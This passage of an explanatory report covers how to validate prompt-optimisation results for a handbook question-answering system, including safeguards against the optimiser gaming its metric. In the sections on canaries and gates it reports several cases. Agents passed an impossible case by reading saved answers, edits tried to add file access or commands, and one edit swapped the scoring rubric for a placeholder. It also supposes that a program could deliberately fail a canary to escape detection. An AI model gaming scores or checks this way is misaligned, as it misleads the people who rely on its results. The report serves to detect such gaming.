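Each run produces a different program. The company should choose which one to deploy by validation score, and use the test scores of the others only to see how much the results vary. If it deploys the program with the highest test score instead, that score tends to overstate the program's performance because luck helped it get selected, which is the bias the test set was meant to avoid.

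### A second measure and a human sample

The checks so far all use the handbook metric, so the company also needs a measure that played no part in optimisation. A judge from another provider could rate whether each quotation supports its answer. If more answers are correct but fewer are supported by their quotations, the company should look for a new pattern in the quotations, such as the same general sentence appearing in every answer.

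Lumer and colleagues used judges from the same company as the agent and the proposer model, so they checked whether the gain depended on those judges. They rescored 12 test questions with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different company. The gain was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original ones. Twelve questions are too few to show that the gain was truly larger, but there is no sign that it depended on the original judges.

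They also had one of their own researchers label 48 pairs of claims and cited sources without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judge that checked whether a source supported the claim agreed with the researcher 80% of the time. In seven of its nine disagreements it was too lenient, usually because the source was on the right topic but didn't contain the fact.

The handbook reviewers should read a random sample of the compiled program's answers as well as the 22 that changed. Both programs apparently got 62 questions right, but some of those answers may be wrong in ways that the judge always accepts. Neither the paired test nor a review of the changes would find them. Even if reviewers read 50 randomly sampled answers and find nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be almost 6%.

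### New sources of questions and new models

Before deployment, the company should also test both versions on questions from a group that contributed none of the original 400, such as staff at a newly acquired warehouse. Fifty questions would be enough to reveal a large drop in performance, though too few to measure a modest gain.

The test set in the deep-research study is only a partial model for this, because its new topics came from the same collection of news as the training topics. Lumer and colleagues suggest splitting the data by document source in narrower fields. For the handbook, the nearest equivalent might be another subsidiary's policies or next year's edition.

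When the task model changes, the company should repeat the paired comparison between the seed prompts and the compiled program on the new model. For their maths task, Mitra and Mahmud took a prompt that GPT-5 had written for GPT-4.1 Mini and ran it on GPT-4o-mini, which solved two of the 30 problems with it and five with the seed prompt. The difference could be chance, since two runs of the same seed prompt had differed by one problem, but the result doesn't support keeping the tuned prompt.

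The provider can also change the model without the company choosing a new one. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner of how provider updates affected prompts for detecting toxic comments. Individual predictions got worse in 10.9% of cases. In 87.9% of the cases where average accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong. The company should request a fixed version of the model where the provider allows it, and otherwise rerun the test questions on a schedule.

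### Gates during optimisation

The acceptance procedure begins when the optimiser has finished. In his field report, Wahi describes a system that also checks every edit during the run, which he built after the gaming cases on contracts and code. An edit has to pass four automatic checks before a language model reviews it:

- It may add no more than one worked example.
- It may change no more than two instructions, or five if the existing rules need restructuring.
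- It may not tell the program to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services.
- The edited prompt must still load, and its output format and task definition must be the same as before.

An edit must pass these checks, and the reviewing model must also approve it. The system then runs the training cases again and keeps the edit only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

Wahi added the format check after an edit changed the program's output from a single record to a list. The answers were correct, but the scoring code couldn't read the list and crashed. Without such a check, an optimiser can discard a good edit because of a formatting error.

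Reviewing an edit before running the cases also saves money, because rejecting a bad edit at that stage avoids nearly all of the token use. In the one run with full records, diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the cases took about 45 million.

#### The frozen test split and the impossible cases

The system divides the cases into training and test sets before optimisation and never changes the division. The models that write and review edits receive only training cases. After each round, the system records the overall test pass rate but not which test cases failed, and warns if the training score has improved but the test score hasn't. This limits leakage, but a developer who uses the test scores to decide when to stop is still selecting on them.

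Wahi also plants canaries, which are cases that agents can pass only by cheating. The idea came from a faulty contract case that required the program to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract gives that answer, so when agents passed the case, Wahi knew they had been reading saved answers.

The handbook company could add a question whose answer isn't in the handbook, such as the code for the stationery cupboard, and make up a random string as the reference answer. If the program produces that string, the reference answers have leaked. If the judge accepts any other answer, the judge is faulty. The question has to stay out of the training set, because GEPA might copy the answer from the feedback into the prompt. It should also stay out of the average score.

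A canary doesn't detect a program that has learned to use phrases the judge scores highly, because those phrases don't help it guess a random string. Wahi adds that a program exploiting the metric could avoid detection by deliberately failing the canary, though he hasn't seen this happen.

#### What the gates stopped

In about fifty rounds of optimisation on ten sets of cases, Wahi counts 13 rejections:

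| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the program to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The program passed an impossible case | 1 |

In one of the six falls, the pass rate went from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewing model had approved all six edits, which is good evidence that reading an edit can't replace testing it. But any optimiser that compares scores before keeping an edit, as GEPA does, would probably have rejected them.

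The special gates therefore account for at most seven rejections, and some of those are doubtful. According to another part of the report, only a person caught the placeholder. The two edits with too many examples came about partly because the system had told the proposer model that it could add three examples, while the check allowed only one. Wahi doesn't say whether any of the rejected edits would have helped.

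Only one set of cases was large enough to provide much evidence about generalisation. It had 100 cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. The training pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points and the held-out rate by 10.5. Wahi thinks the two rates are unlikely to have risen together by coincidence, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two cases. A paired test on so few cases would not establish the gain, and rerunning an unchanged set typically moved the result by up to one case. No gate rejected anything during that run, so the result isn't evidence that the gates helped.

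The study also had no control group without the gates, and Wahi leaves the comparison with another optimiser to a companion paper. The 13 rejections therefore show what the gates stopped, but not whether the final programs were better for it. The automatic checks are still worth copying because they take little effort, particularly the format check and the impossible case.

These gates assume that the labels and scores reaching the optimiser are genuine. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (EACL, March 2026) found that tampered feedback can make optimised prompts less safe. The company should therefore control who can change the labels, the judge and any user ratings that feed into the metric.
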